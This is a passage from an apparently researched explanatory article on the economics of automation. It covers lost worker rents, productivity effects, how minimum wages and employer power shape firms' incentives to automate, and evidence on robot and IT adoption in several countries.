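Pay premiums may partly reflect skill, because people with the same education, age and sex can differ in ability, and the more able may work in better-paying industries. The wage-loss measure avoids this problem by following the same person from one job to the next. It gives only 20 per cent, compared with 39 per cent from premiums, so some of the premium figure is probably due to skill. Even 20 per cent may be too high, since people who lose a job also lose pay for knowledge that was useful only in that job, and the study does not count that pay as a rent.

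If a union lost power and pay fell in jobs that survived, the fall would look like rents lost to automation in the percentile data. The job-move estimates help to rule out this error because they keep each job's rent fixed and count only moves between jobs. Most groups moved towards lower-rent jobs over the period, and automation accounts for between a third and two-thirds of the differences between groups.

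### The effect on inequality and productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo use these estimates in a model of the whole economy, in which displaced workers compete with other groups and spending shifts between industries. They find that automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between the 500 groups. Lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points, or about a tenth of the whole rise, and lower demand for the exposed groups' labour accounts for the other 42. Dizikes's article on the study attributes about a fifth of the whole rise in income inequality to the targeting of well-paid workers, but a fifth is the share of automation's contribution, and the figures cover only gaps between groups.

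Lost rents matter most for workers without a college degree. In the model, automation lowers the real wages of men without a degree by 8 per cent, but would have lowered them by only 2.4 per cent if no rents had been lost. Their actual wages fell by 6.5 per cent. For women without a degree, lost rents turn a gain of 2.4 per cent into a loss of 2.2 per cent. Their actual wages rose by 10.6 per cent, so other changes must have more than offset automation.

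In the model, automation raised TFP by 3.0 per cent over the 36 years by lowering production costs, but reduced it by 2.7 per cent by moving workers into jobs where they add less to output. The net gain was 0.3 per cent, in a period when American TFP rose by roughly a third. Automation raised average pay by 0.5 per cent, and would have raised it by 4.5 per cent without the lost rents. Output rose by 14.4 per cent, but most of the extra output went into building the machines, so consumption rose by only about 0.5 per cent.

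The range of 60 to 90 per cent comes from two assumed values for the rent. With a rent of 35 per cent, lost rents cancel 90 per cent of the gain from cheaper production. With a rent of 20 per cent, they cancel nearly 60 per cent, and TFP rises by 1.3 per cent. The headline range excludes a third case, a rent of 50 per cent, in which TFP falls by 0.5 per cent. In a July 2023 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo had estimated that automation lowered TFP by 0.7 per cent and explained 60 per cent of the rise in inequality between groups, with lost rents accounting for 16 of those 60 percentage points. The gain from cheaper production was 3 per cent in both versions, so the net effect changed sign because the estimated loss became smaller.

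### The assumed cost saving

All these results assume that machines cut the cost of the tasks they took over by 30 per cent. That figure is for industrial robots in manufacturing, which Acemoglu and Restrepo studied in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). In the rent study they apply it to every industry, and to software and other machinery, because, they say, they lack detailed data on what other technologies cost and how much they raised productivity. They suggest that later work could use separate estimates for each industry. Much of the automation in the study took place in offices and shops, where the saving from software could have been larger or smaller than 30 per cent.

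The assumption matters because the loss of rents does not depend on how much the machines save. In the earlier example of a group that loses a tenth of its work, raising the saving from 30 to 50 per cent increases the gain from 2.4 to about 4 per cent of output, while the loss stays at 2.1 per cent. The next table uses the formula from the previous section to show lost rents as a share of the gain. Where the share is above 100 per cent, automation lowers productivity.

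| Rent in automated jobs | Machines save 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 42% | 33% |
| 35% | 130% | 86% | 65% | 52% |
| 50% | 167% | 111% | 83% | 67% |

The full model gives slightly higher figures in the 30 per cent column (58, 90 and 116 per cent). With a rent of 35 per cent, the assumed saving of 30 per cent is only 4 percentage points above the break-even point. If machines saved 50 per cent on average, TFP would rise by about 5 per cent instead of 3, and the net gain would be more than 2 per cent instead of 0.3.

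The full model's estimate of the rent, 35 per cent, is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 59 per cent. Over that range, even if the saving was exactly 30 per cent, the simple formula implies that lost rents could have cancelled anywhere from about a third of the gain to more than all of it. There is fairly good evidence that workers lost some rents to automation, but much weaker evidence that this cancelled most of automation's benefit to productivity.

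The offset is an average across machines that saved a great deal and others that barely paid for themselves, so even an offset of 90 per cent would not mean that nine machines in ten were wasteful. Acemoglu told Dizikes that "good automation at the margins is being bundled with not-so-good automation."

### Other explanations for the same data

The labour share of American output fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and economists disagree about why. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, list technology, globalisation, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change among the leading explanations. Acemoglu and Restrepo try to isolate the effect of technology by using only the part of the fall associated with robots, software and machinery. But an industry that bought robots may also have faced more imports or lost union members,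 so their method could attribute some of the effect of those changes to automation. Their definition of routine work also affects the result. If only the most routine quarter of jobs could be automated, the rent estimated from pay within groups falls from 37 to 24 per cent, and if 40 per cent of jobs could be, it falls to 29 per cent.

The timing of the losses is another reason to doubt the estimates. For every 10 points of displacement, groups lost rents worth 3.7 per cent of their pay: 3.0 per cent in the 1980s and 0.7 per cent between 1990 and 2016. The later loss is too small to distinguish from zero. The job-move estimates place less of the loss in the 1980s, about 60 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that firms automated the highest-rent jobs first and those with smaller rents later, which fits their theory. However, their industry data on labour shares begin in 1987, and they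 scale up the changes after that year to cover the whole period. They therefore have little direct information about automation in the decade when most of the estimated loss occurred.

Trade was also removing worker rents in those years. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate by George Borjas and Valerie Ramey (1995) that trade raised the pay advantage of college graduates by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent between 1976 and 1990, and that 15 to 33 per cent of this effect came from the loss of high-rent jobs in industries exposed to imports. The corresponding share for automation is about a fifth. This similarity makes the estimate for automation more believable, but it also means that one cause could easily be mistaken for the other.

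Bound and Johnson (1992), in *Changes in the Structure of Wages in the 1980's*, compared several explanations for changes in relative pay and concluded that the main cause was new technology, which shifted demand towards skilled workers. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, lost rents explained 10 to 20 per cent of the changes in pay between groups from 1979 to 1988. That figure includes rents lost for any reason, such as the decline of unions, whereas the newer estimate of about a tenth includes only rents lost to automation, over a much longer period.

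None of this evidence shows a firm choosing between a worker and a machine. A group can lose high-rent jobs because a well-paying factory automates, but also because it closes, moves abroad or hands work to a cheaper contractor. The study's closest evidence on firms' decisions is a comparison of the 49 industries, in which those that paid higher rents automated more. When the economists compare manufacturing industries only with one another, and non-manufacturing industries only with one another, the link remains clear for pay premiums but is no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for the other three measures of rent. They say that records linking workers, their employers and the technology each employer bought would allow better tests.

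Autor and Kausik view the falling labour share more favourably. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so pay can rise as the share falls if automation raises output enough. They estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the American labour share raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent, and that the share's decline accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This does not contradict the estimates for exposed groups, because average pay can rise even if workers lose out when machines take over their tasks. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that automation added only 0.5 per cent to average pay. The difference arises partly because Autor and Kausik assume a competitive economy, in which workers have no rents to lose.

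## How a minimum wage changes the incentive to automate

A minimum wage is the easiest source of a wage wedge to study, because the law sets its size and when it takes effect. In a competitive labour market, a minimum wage gives firms a reason to use more machines. Where employers have power over wages, a moderate minimum can lead them to use fewer, and only a high one leads to more automation.

### A wage floor in a competitive market

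A minimum wage can create the wedge in the earlier example, where a firm that had to pay $27 an hour bought a $24 machine instead. Economists call this switch from workers to machines the substitution effect. A minimum wage also has a scale effect, because firms that pay more for labour raise their prices, sell less and need fewer workers and machines. It can therefore reduce employment without causing any automation.

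Sorkin (2015), in *Are There Long-Run Effects of the Minimum Wage?*, gives a simple formula for the two effects. For each 1 per cent rise in the wage, the percentage change in low-paid jobs in the long run is

−γ × (1 − α) − α

Here 1 − α is low-paid labour's share of firms' costs, and γ (gamma) is the percentage by which sales fall when prices rise by 1 per cent. For American restaurants, Sorkin sets the cost share at 0.1 and γ at 0.6. A 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage then raises costs and prices by about 1 per cent, so customers buy 0.6 per cent fewer meals. Restaurants also use about 9 per cent less low-paid labour for each meal, so nearly all the lost jobs come from substitution.

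The 9 per cent figure depends on the assumption that restaurants spend the same share of their budget on low-paid labour whatever the wage. The formula also groups machines with land, materials and better-paid staff, so some of the substitution it measures, such as buying ready-chopped vegetables, is not automation in the restaurant.

### Why small firms may not respond

Many machines have a fixed cost, which a firm pays however much it uses them. Suppose a machine costs $56,000 a year to install and maintain, plus $8 for each hour of labour it replaces. At a wage of $12, it saves $4 for each of those hours, so it pays for itself only if it replaces at least 14,000 hours a year, or about seven full-time workers. If a minimum wage raises pay to $15, the machine saves $7 an hour, and the threshold falls to 8,000 hours, or about four workers.

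The higher wage therefore changes the decision only in firms with four to seven workers doing this task. Larger firms would have bought the machine anyway, and smaller ones still would not buy it. If the fixed cost were ten times as high, the range would be 40 to 70 workers, and no small firm would respond. *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2022) uses a fixed cost of this kind to explain why larger and more productive firms are more likely to automate. Firm size matters less if suppliers rent out machines by the hour, because the customer then has little or no fixed cost.

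### Why the response can take years

Hicks expected most job losses to come only when firms replaced their plant. Later models build in this delay by assuming that equipment is "putty-clay", meaning that its design is flexible before purchase and fixed afterwards. A firm can choose between designs that need many workers and designs that need few, but once the equipment is in place, the firm can change its staffing only by replacing the equipment or leaving it idle.

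Sorkin cites a study of American sock factories in the 1930s, when the first federal minimum wages raised their labour costs. In the most labour-intensive process, one machine knitted the top of the sock and a worker carried it by hand to a second machine. Two years after the change in relative labour costs, the low-wage factories had cut their use of these machines by less than a quarter.

In Sorkin's own model, about 8 per cent of machines wear out each year. After a permanent 15 per cent rise in the minimum wage, restaurant employment falls by 0.06 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the wage at first, by 0.25 per cent after six years and by 0.55 per cent in the long run. These figures include better-paid staff, so the final effect is smaller than the one for low-paid jobs alone. The scale effect is immediate because prices rise at once, but most of the substitution happens only as old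 machines wear out.

The incentive to automate also depends on the wages firms expect over a machine's life, which may be a decade, and inflation has usually eroded American minimum wages between rises. Sorkin simulates a minimum wage that goes up by 15 per cent every seven years and then loses 2.2 per cent a year to inflation. Firms choose equipment to suit its average level, so employment is about 3 per cent lower than if the wage stayed at its lowest point. But employment barely changes around each rise, so a researcher who looked only at those dates would see a small immediate effect that did not grow. Sorkin also ran the model with actual American minimum wages and applied a standard statistical method to the simulated data. The resulting estimates showed almost no difference between short-run and long-run effects, even though the difference in the model was large.

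In *Industry Dynamics and the Minimum Wage*, Aaronson, French and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of putty-clay equipment in restaurants. If existing restaurants cannot change their staffing, some should close after a minimum wage rise, and new ones designed for higher wages should open. A model in which every restaurant can adjust freely predicts more closures but fewer openings. They studied increases in California, Illinois, Minnesota, Oregon and Washington DC between 2001 and 2006, comparing restaurants near the border with those on the other side, where the minimum had not risen.

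The estimates imply that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage increases the share of fast-food restaurants that close in a year from 5.7 to 7.1 per cent, and the share that are new from 8.7 to 9.9 per cent. Employment at restaurants that stayed open hardly changed. The effects on closures and openings were larger among chains, which spend a smaller share of revenue on staff.

This pattern fits the putty-clay model well, but the evidence has gaps. The main results cover restaurants with more than 15 employees, and both effects almost vanish when the sample includes the smallest restaurants. The increase in openings also loses statistical significance under a stricter method of calculating the margin of error. Most importantly, the data show how many people each restaurant employed but not what equipment it used, so Aaronson and colleagues can only infer that the new restaurants relied more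 on machines.

In the study's calibrated model, each 1 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduces employment by 0.08 per cent after one year and by 0.40 per cent after about 18 years. The scale effect accounts for about two-thirds of the first-year loss. The long-run loss depends on how easily restaurants can replace labour with other inputs, which the study takes from earlier research. Halving that ease of substitution lowers the long-run loss to 0.24 per cent, which is still well above the first-year loss.

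### When employers have power over wages

So far we have assumed that a firm can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage. A firm with monopsony power has to raise its pay to attract more workers, perhaps because there are few other employers nearby or because people differ in which jobs they like. It usually cannot pay newcomers more than existing staff for the same work, so it has to raise their pay too when it hires more people.

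Suppose a firm needs 100 units of work done each hour. One worker or one machine can do each unit, and a machine costs $18 an hour. To attract L workers the firm must pay each of them

wage = 10 + 0.1 × L

so 40 workers will come for $14 an hour, 60 for $16 and 80 for $18.

With no minimum wage, the firm hires 40 people at $14 and uses 60 machines. To hire a 41st worker, it would have to raise everyone's wage to $14.10. The new worker would cost $14.10, and the extra 10 cents for each of the other 40 would add $4, for a total of $18.10. That is more than a machine costs, so the firm buys the machine, even though someone would do the work for almost $4 less.

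Now suppose the law sets a minimum wage of $16. The firm has to pay everyone $16 anyway, so each worker from the 41st to the 60th costs $16 and no longer raises anyone else's pay. That is cheaper than an $18 machine, so the firm hires 60 people and cuts its machines from 60 to 40. It stops there because a 61st worker would want $16.10, and paying that to everyone would make the extra hire cost $22.10.

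At a minimum of $19, every worker costs more than a machine. Ninety people would like a job at that wage, but the firm hires none of them and uses 100 machines.

| Minimum wage | Workers | Machines | Firm's cost per hour | Economy's loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | $1,640 | $80 |
| $16 | 60 | 40 | $1,680 | $20 |
| Just under $18 | about 80 | about 20 | about $1,800 | about $0 |
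| $19 | 0 | 100 | $1,800 | $320 |

The last column compares each outcome with the best one for the economy, which is to use a person whenever their alternative is worth less than $18. That is true of the first 80 workers. Without a minimum wage, machines do the work of 40 people whose alternatives are worth between $14 and $18, which wastes an average of $2 each, or $80 in all. With a minimum wage of $19, machines replace all 80, including people whose alternatives are worth little more than $10.

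In both cases the firm compares the $18 machine with a labour cost above the worker's opportunity cost. With a $19 minimum wage, the law creates this gap. Without a minimum, the gap arises because the firm must raise its other workers' pay to hire one more. Acemoglu and Restrepo liken this to a tax on hiring and note that it encourages excessive automation much as a wage wedge does.

Employment falls suddenly from 80 workers to none because every machine in the example costs $18. If some tasks were harder to automate than others, employment would fall more gradually. The example also treats a worker's next best wage as the full value of their time. If other local employers also underpay, people produce more in those jobs than they earn, and the waste without a minimum wage is smaller than $80.

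A common measure of employer power is the markdown, the gap between what an extra worker adds to the firm's revenue and what that worker earns. Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market*, express it as a percentage of the wage. In the example, an extra worker earns $14 and saves the firm the $18 it would spend on a machine, so the markdown is 29 per cent of the wage. The worker's pay is 78 per cent of what they add, which is realistic for the United States, where several recent estimates put the average between 65 and 85 per cent.

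### Does employer power lead to more machines?

Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023) build the same reasoning into a task model in *Monopsony and Automation*. A firm with enough power over wages may buy a machine that costs more than the worker it replaces, because having fewer workers lets it pay the remaining ones less. They conclude that a minimum wage could reduce automation where firms have this power.

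To test the model, they compare 722 American commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work, between 1990 and 2015. They use the concentration of employment among a few firms as a sign of employers' power over wages. On average, exposure to one more robot per thousand workers reduced employment by about 2 per cent. The reduction was about 60 per cent larger in areas at the 75th percentile of concentration than in those at the 25th, and the fall in hourly wages was 35 per cent larger.

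The result is consistent with their model but does not confirm it. They had no data on how many robots each area installed, and estimated each area's exposure from its 1970 mix of industries and the spread of robots in five European countries. Firms in concentrated areas may have installed more robots than estimated, but displaced workers there also have fewer employers to turn to, so employment could have fallen further with the same number of robots. In the model, jobs disappear mainly in concentrated markets if a new machine is attractive only to firms with power over wages, but employment can fall more in competitive markets if the machine is attractive to every firm.

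Balmaceda (2025), in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, argues that firms automate fewer jobs as their power over wages grows, although still more than would be efficient. The disagreement may arise because the models describe different decisions. In Balmaceda's model, a firm first decides whether to automate a job and sets a wage only if it keeps people in it. Employer power lowers that wage, which gives the firm a reason to keep them. In the worked example, the firm saves $160 an hour by employing 40 people at $14 instead of using machines for their work, so it would not automate the whole job. It prefers machines only when the alternative is hiring more people. Employer power could therefore protect existing jobs from automation while encouraging firms to expand with machines.

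Balmaceda's evidence also points to less automation. Companies that install and program robots are less common in American commuting zones with concentrated labour markets. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration lowers the probability of finding such a company by 5 to 7.5 percentage points, after controlling for population, industry and other local conditions. But these companies can serve customers in other areas, so their location is a rough guide to where robots are. Countries where manufacturers pay less relative to the value workers add also import fewer robots, but this link is not statistically significant after controlling for national income, and there is almost no link among rich countries.

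*Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption* (Rubens, 2022) supports the view that employer power increases the use of machines, but for another reason. It studies Illinois coal mines between 1884 and 1902, when mechanical coal cutters were spreading. Workers in isolated mining towns had few other employers to choose from. Rubens estimates that a 5 per cent increase in the mine owners' bargaining power would have raised the use of cutting machines by 45 per cent and reduced coal output by 14 per cent.

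In this model, owners buy more machines because they can keep more of the gains, whereas stronger unions would claim a share through higher wages. The extra machines are not necessarily wasteful. If owners could not change their equipment, their greater power would lower the combined gains of owners, workers and customers by 1.7 per cent. With the extra machines, those gains rise by 0.7 per cent, although workers and customers still lose. These figures come from simulations, but they show that a link between employer power and automation does not prove that firms automate too much.

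Automation may also increase employer power. Byambasuren (2025) finds that exposure to robots gave employers more power over routine workers in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. Researchers who simply compare employer power with robot numbers could mistake this effect for an effect of employer power on automation.

### How high is too high?

In the worked example, the turning point is $18, the cost of the machine. For a whole economy, the turning point depends on how far employers hold down pay and how easily they can replace low-paid workers. *The Macroeconomic Dynamics of Labor Market Policies* (Hurst, Kehoe and colleagues, 2025) models the United States with employer power and putty-clay equipment, based on wages from 2017 to 2019. In this model, a minimum wage of $8 an hour eventually raises employment among people without a college degree, $11 leaves it unchanged and $15 lowers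 it.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that workers earn about 75 per cent of the value they add. If they earned 95 per cent, the $11 minimum would reduce employment among people without a degree by nearly 9 per cent. Restaurant prices tend to rise after minimum wage increases, which is one reason to be cautious about assuming that employers have a lot of power over wages. Sorkin notes that these price increases fit poorly with the standard monopsony prediction that firms hire more people and produce more. But Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, finds small effects on employment and a sharp fall in the rate at which workers left their jobs, as monopsony would predict.

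Employment adjusts much faster in the Hurst model than in the earlier putty-clay models, because firms can leave their least productive equipment idle instead of waiting for it to wear out. After a $15 minimum wage takes effect, 66 per cent of the eventual change in employment happens within 30 months and 89 per cent within five years. In a version where firms always run all their equipment, only 25 per cent of the change happens within 30 months.

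The delay has a large effect on who gains. A person who earned $7.50 before the $15 minimum sees their income double at first, because firms have not yet cut back on low-paid staff. Over time, firms buy equipment that needs fewer of these workers and more of those who previously earned around $12, and the low-paid group's income eventually falls by over 60 per cent. When both periods are counted and later years are given less weight, a worker who was in the labour market from the start still gains about 40 per cent, but a similar worker who enters five or ten years later loses.

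Hurst and colleagues study equipment that changes which workers a firm needs, so their results are only indirect evidence about automation. For example, a restaurant might buy a complex oven that lets one experienced cook replace two beginners. Low-paid jobs disappear, but a person still does the cooking.

### Training workers instead of replacing them

A firm that has to pay more for a worker can also try to make that worker more productive. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 1999 that a minimum wage can encourage firms to pay for training because it narrows the wage gap between less skilled and more skilled workers.

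Suppose an untrained worker produces $17 an hour and a trained one $20, and that training costs the firm $1 an hour. Because changing jobs is hard, the firm can pay either worker $3 less than they produce. It could also buy a machine that does the untrained worker's job for $15.50 an hour. The table shows the firm's hourly profit from each choice.

| Firm's choice | No minimum wage | $16 minimum | $18 minimum |
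|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an untrained worker | $3.00 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Train the worker | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Buy the machine | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

Without a minimum wage, training costs the firm $1 and adds $3 of output, but the worker's pay rises by the same $3, from $14 to $17, so the firm does not train anyone. A $16 minimum raises the untrained worker's pay by $2 but leaves the trained worker's at $17. Training now adds only $1 to wages and still adds $3 to output, so the firm trains the worker. If training were impossible, the firm would buy the machine instead. With an $18 minimum, even a trained worker is less profitable than the machine, so the firm automates.

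The same reasoning applies to equipment that helps people work faster. In a 2003 article, Acemoglu suggested that compressed pay gave European firms more reason than American ones to invest in technology that made less skilled workers more productive. A minimum wage can therefore increase spending on equipment without shifting any tasks from workers to machines, and a study that counts all investment as automation would overstate how much automation the minimum wage caused.

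The argument holds only in an imperfect labour market. If other employers competed fully for trained workers, those workers' pay would rise to $20 and the firm could not recover the cost of training them. Workers would have to pay for their own training by accepting a lower starting wage, which a minimum wage might forbid. A minimum wage therefore tends to reduce training in a competitive market.

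### What data could test

The clearest test is whether low-paid employment and machine use move in opposite directions after a modest increase in the minimum wage. In a competitive market, firms should employ fewer low-paid workers and use more machines. If employers have power over wages, they should employ more low-paid workers and use fewer machines, until the minimum is high enough to make machines cheaper than workers. A study that averages over many local labour markets could find no effect on machine use because increases in some places cancel out decreases in others. Separating places by how far the new minimum exceeds local pay, and by how many employers compete there, would help to reveal these opposing effects.

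The effect should also depend on firm size. Because machines have fixed costs, adoption should rise most among firms that were previously just too small for a machine to pay for itself. For expensive machines, these are large firms. But if large firms also have the most power over wages, a modest minimum wage could lead some of them to hire people instead.

Automation should be concentrated in tasks that paid less than the new minimum and that an available machine can do. The new minimum gives firms no new reason to automate tasks that already paid well above it. Job losses in tasks that no machine can do would point to the scale effect or to a switch towards more skilled workers. A firm could replace its lowest-paid staff with machines and hire others to run them without changing its total employment, so researchers need data on individual jobs.

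After a minimum wage increase, prices and closures should respond first, and equipment later. Firms should also respond more to an increase they expect to last. Oregon began linking its minimum wage to consumer prices in 2003. If Sorkin's account is right, restaurants there should have moved to less labour-intensive equipment faster than restaurants in states where inflation eroded the real value of an equally large increase.

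## Evidence on minimum wages and investment in robots and software

Studies from the United States and China find that firms become more likely to buy robots when the minimum wage rises. American shops, hotels and restaurants also spend more on information technology. The effects on robot purchases are small in absolute terms because few firms use robots. Total investment sometimes falls, since a firm that opens fewer branches can spend less overall while automating the branches it keeps.

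### How researchers isolate the effect of a minimum wage

Gustafson and Kotter found in *Minimum Wage and Corporate Policies* (2018) that between 1987 and 2013, American states tended to raise their minimum wages when unemployment had been low. Firms also invest more in good times, so a simple comparison shows investment rising along with minimum wages. In their data, that link is no longer statistically significant once they control for lasting differences between firms and for nationwide changes from year to year.

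Researchers usually deal with this problem by using difference-in-differences. They measure the change over time in a place that raised its minimum wage, then subtract the change over the same period in a place that did not. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 factories use robots in one state and 15 in another. Only the first state raises its minimum wage, and four years later the figures are 32 and 24. Robot use grew by 12 factories per 1,000 in the first state and by 9 in the second, so the estimated effect is 3 factories per 1,000.

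The subtraction removes the effects of constant differences between the states, such as a larger car industry in one of them, and of changes that affect both equally, such as cheaper robots. It gives the right answer only if robot use would have grown by the same amount in both states without the minimum wage increase, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't test this assumption directly, but they can check whether robot use grew by similar amounts in both states before the minimum wage rose.

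A border comparison makes the assumption more believable by using only firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state line. These firms have much the same customers and local economy but face different minimum wages. However, because the counties are so close, workers can commute to the better-paid side, and employers on the other side may have to raise pay to keep them. Part of the increase then reaches the comparison group, which makes the estimate too small.

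Neighbouring counties may also be less alike than they seem. Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *What's Across the Border?*, re-examine an influential 2010 study that compared pairs of counties across state borders and found no link between minimum wages and restaurant employment. Replacing these pairs with commuting zones that cross state lines, which they consider a better definition of a local economy, overturns the result. They conclude that county pairs make the effect on jobs look too favourable. If this is because counties with rising minimum wages have stronger economies than their neighbours, border studies could also overstate how much minimum wages raise investment in machines.

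### Robots in American factories

Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, linked records of robot imports to Census data on American manufacturers from 1992 to 2021. *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the data cover about 240,000 single-plant firms. Having only one plant per firm makes it clear which state's minimum wage applied. A firm counts as an adopter once it starts importing robots from suppliers in Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

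The economists find that a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8 per cent of its average rate. The border comparison gives 8.4 per cent. The result holds when they control for a firm's size, age and industry, and for right-to-work laws, which stop unions from requiring workers to pay dues. A state-level analysis gives a similar figure.

An 8 per cent rise is much less than a rise of 8 percentage points. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) cites a 2018 survey in which 1.3 per cent of American firms outside farming used robotics. An 8 per cent rise would take that share to 1.4 per cent, or one extra firm in every 1,000. Robots are more common in factories. In Germany, 8.2 per cent of manufacturing plants used them in 2018, and the same proportional rise would add almost seven plants in every 1,000. Fewer firms buy their first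 robot in any one year than already use one, so the effect on yearly adoption would be smaller than either figure.

Import records miss robots that a firm buys from an American supplier, including foreign-made ones imported by a distributor. This lowers the measured adoption rate, but it need not distort the percentage effect unless minimum wages also change where firms buy robots. The restriction to single-plant firms is more serious, because a few large users own most robots. In Germany, the top 5 per cent of robot-using plants have about half of the total. The American estimate is therefore a weak guide to how car makers and other large companies respond to minimum wages.

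The effect may also have grown over time. According to the economics blog econlife (2026), the researchers worry that their averages are too low because adoption sped up in the later years. The averages also combine factories where nobody earns the minimum wage with factories where many people do, and the response should be larger where many do.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did not measure how jobs or pay changed after firms bought robots. One of the co-authors, Robert Seamans, stresses in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful." He recommends retraining and other support for workers.

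### Robots in Turkey, China and Germany

Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5 per cent in 2016. Because the increase applied nationwide, *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) compares firms by their exposure to it, measured as the share of each firm's employees who earned about the minimum wage in 2015. It then examines whether the more exposed firms imported more robots after the increase.

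Turkish manufacturers more exposed to the minimum wage did not import more robots on average, but that average mostly reflects small firms, which rarely import robots. Only 716 of 465,587 manufacturers had imported a robot, and 258 of those were among the 2,006 firms with at least 250 employees. Exposure did increase robot imports among these large firms and, to a lesser extent, among firms with 50 to 249 employees, which is the pattern high fixed costs would produce.

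The effect on robot imports is modest even in large firms. Akgunduz and his co-authors report that a one-point increase in the share of minimum-wage workers raises a large firm's probability of importing robots by 2.7 per cent. The figure is plausible only if "one point" means going from no minimum-wage workers to only minimum-wage workers, and "2.7 per cent" means 2.7 percentage points. On that reading, a large firm with 40 per cent of its staff on the minimum wage would be about 0.8 percentage points more likely to import robots than one with 10 per cent. About 13 per cent of large firms had imported robots at some point.

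The response in large firms built up gradually after 2016, as one would expect if firms wait for old equipment to wear out. The evidence that robots replaced the workers whom theory would predict is weaker. Among large firms, the effect was stronger where more of the minimum-wage staff had blue-collar jobs, but the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The equivalent result for routine jobs is not significant. Minimum-wage workers also make up only 4.8 per cent of staff at firms that import robots, compared with over 40 per cent of all employees.

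*Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) compares neighbouring cities on either side of provincial borders. Between 2004 and 2007, minimum wages had a negligible effect on robot imports. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage raised the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points, from an average of 0.19 per cent. This is a relative increase of 58 per cent, about seven times the American figure, but it means only about one extra firm in 900.

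The change between the two periods may reflect the cost of robots relative to wages. In the earlier years, Chinese wages may have been so low that even a large increase left workers cheaper than robots. Alternatively, robots may have been too rare before 2008 for a small effect to be detectable in the data.

*The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also finds that higher minimum wages led Chinese firms to import more robots. The effect was larger in big firms and in industries that rely on routine work or use a lot of labour. Fan and his co-authors, however, find stronger effects in industries that rely on skilled labour. Some industries may fit both descriptions, but Fan's result is hard to explain if firms were simply replacing their lowest-paid workers.

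An earlier version of the work, which Freeman (2020) summarises, estimates that one robot replaces about 15 workers, yet firms that adopted robots employed more people afterwards. This is possible if lower costs let them win customers from rivals. The rivals may then have cut jobs, so employment at the adopting firms does not show the effect on total employment.

Germany introduced its minimum wage in 2015. Deng and colleagues used a survey in which plants reported their own robots, since import records would miss the many robots made in Germany. The share of manufacturing plants with robots rose from 5.2 per cent in 2014 to 8.2 per cent in 2018. Plants that had to raise pay because of the new law were more likely to adopt robots.

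In a 2020 draft, Deng and colleagues said that plants affected by the minimum wage were more likely to adopt robots, but in the published version they call the evidence suggestive and the analysis correlational. Only 184 plants in the sample adopted robots during the period, so there are few cases from which to estimate the law's effect. Labour shortages also predicted adoption, so some German plants may have bought robots because workers were scarce, rather than because the law had pushed pay above what workers could get elsewhere.

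### Computers and software in shops, hotels and restaurants

Robots are used mainly in factories, but most minimum-wage workers have jobs elsewhere. Retail employed 18.6 per cent of American minimum-wage workers in 2018, and hotels and restaurants employed another 30.6 per cent. Dai and Qiu (2024), in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, study IT budgets in these industries, using surveys by a marketing company that sells the data to IT suppliers.

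The study selects 13 minimum wage increases of at least 25 cents an hour between 2014 and 2017, 12 by states and one by Washington DC. It uses only the first large increase in each place because firms would have expected later ones. In each case, a neighbouring state left its minimum wage unchanged for several years before and after. The study compares 5,852 shops, hotels and restaurants in counties along these borders.

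After minimum wages rose by an average of about 12 per cent, IT budgets rose by 0.512 percentage points of revenue relative to the comparison group. That is an increase of 22.4 per cent from a base of 2.289 per cent. Budgets on the two sides of the border moved together before the increases, hardly differed in the year of the change, and then stayed about half a percentage point of revenue apart for the next three years. Dai and Qiu also looked for spillover effects across the border and found no significant ones.

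Dai and Qiu's preferred estimate is $35,594 a year per establishment, and their other estimates range from $10,328 to $66,808. The preferred estimate is probably too high, because they multiply 0.512 per cent by average revenue, and establishments with high revenue tend to spend a smaller share of it on IT. Average IT budgets before the increases were $82,630, and 22.4 per cent of that is about $18,500.

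Employment fell by 2.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, or about one job in an average establishment of 37 people. A full-time job at $9 an hour costs roughly $18,000 a year, so the extra IT spending was about as large as the pay it may have saved. Employment fell most in industries with the most routine jobs, which suggests that some of the spending replaced workers.

An IT budget is still a loose measure of automation, because it includes Wi-Fi, printers and technical support as well as software that takes over a task. The number of computers per employee rose by 8.6 per cent, but the fall in the number of employees alone accounts for about a third of that rise. Dai and Qiu also note that some technology needs workers, such as staff who help customers use it. A higher minimum wage makes that technology more expensive to run and could reduce investment in it.

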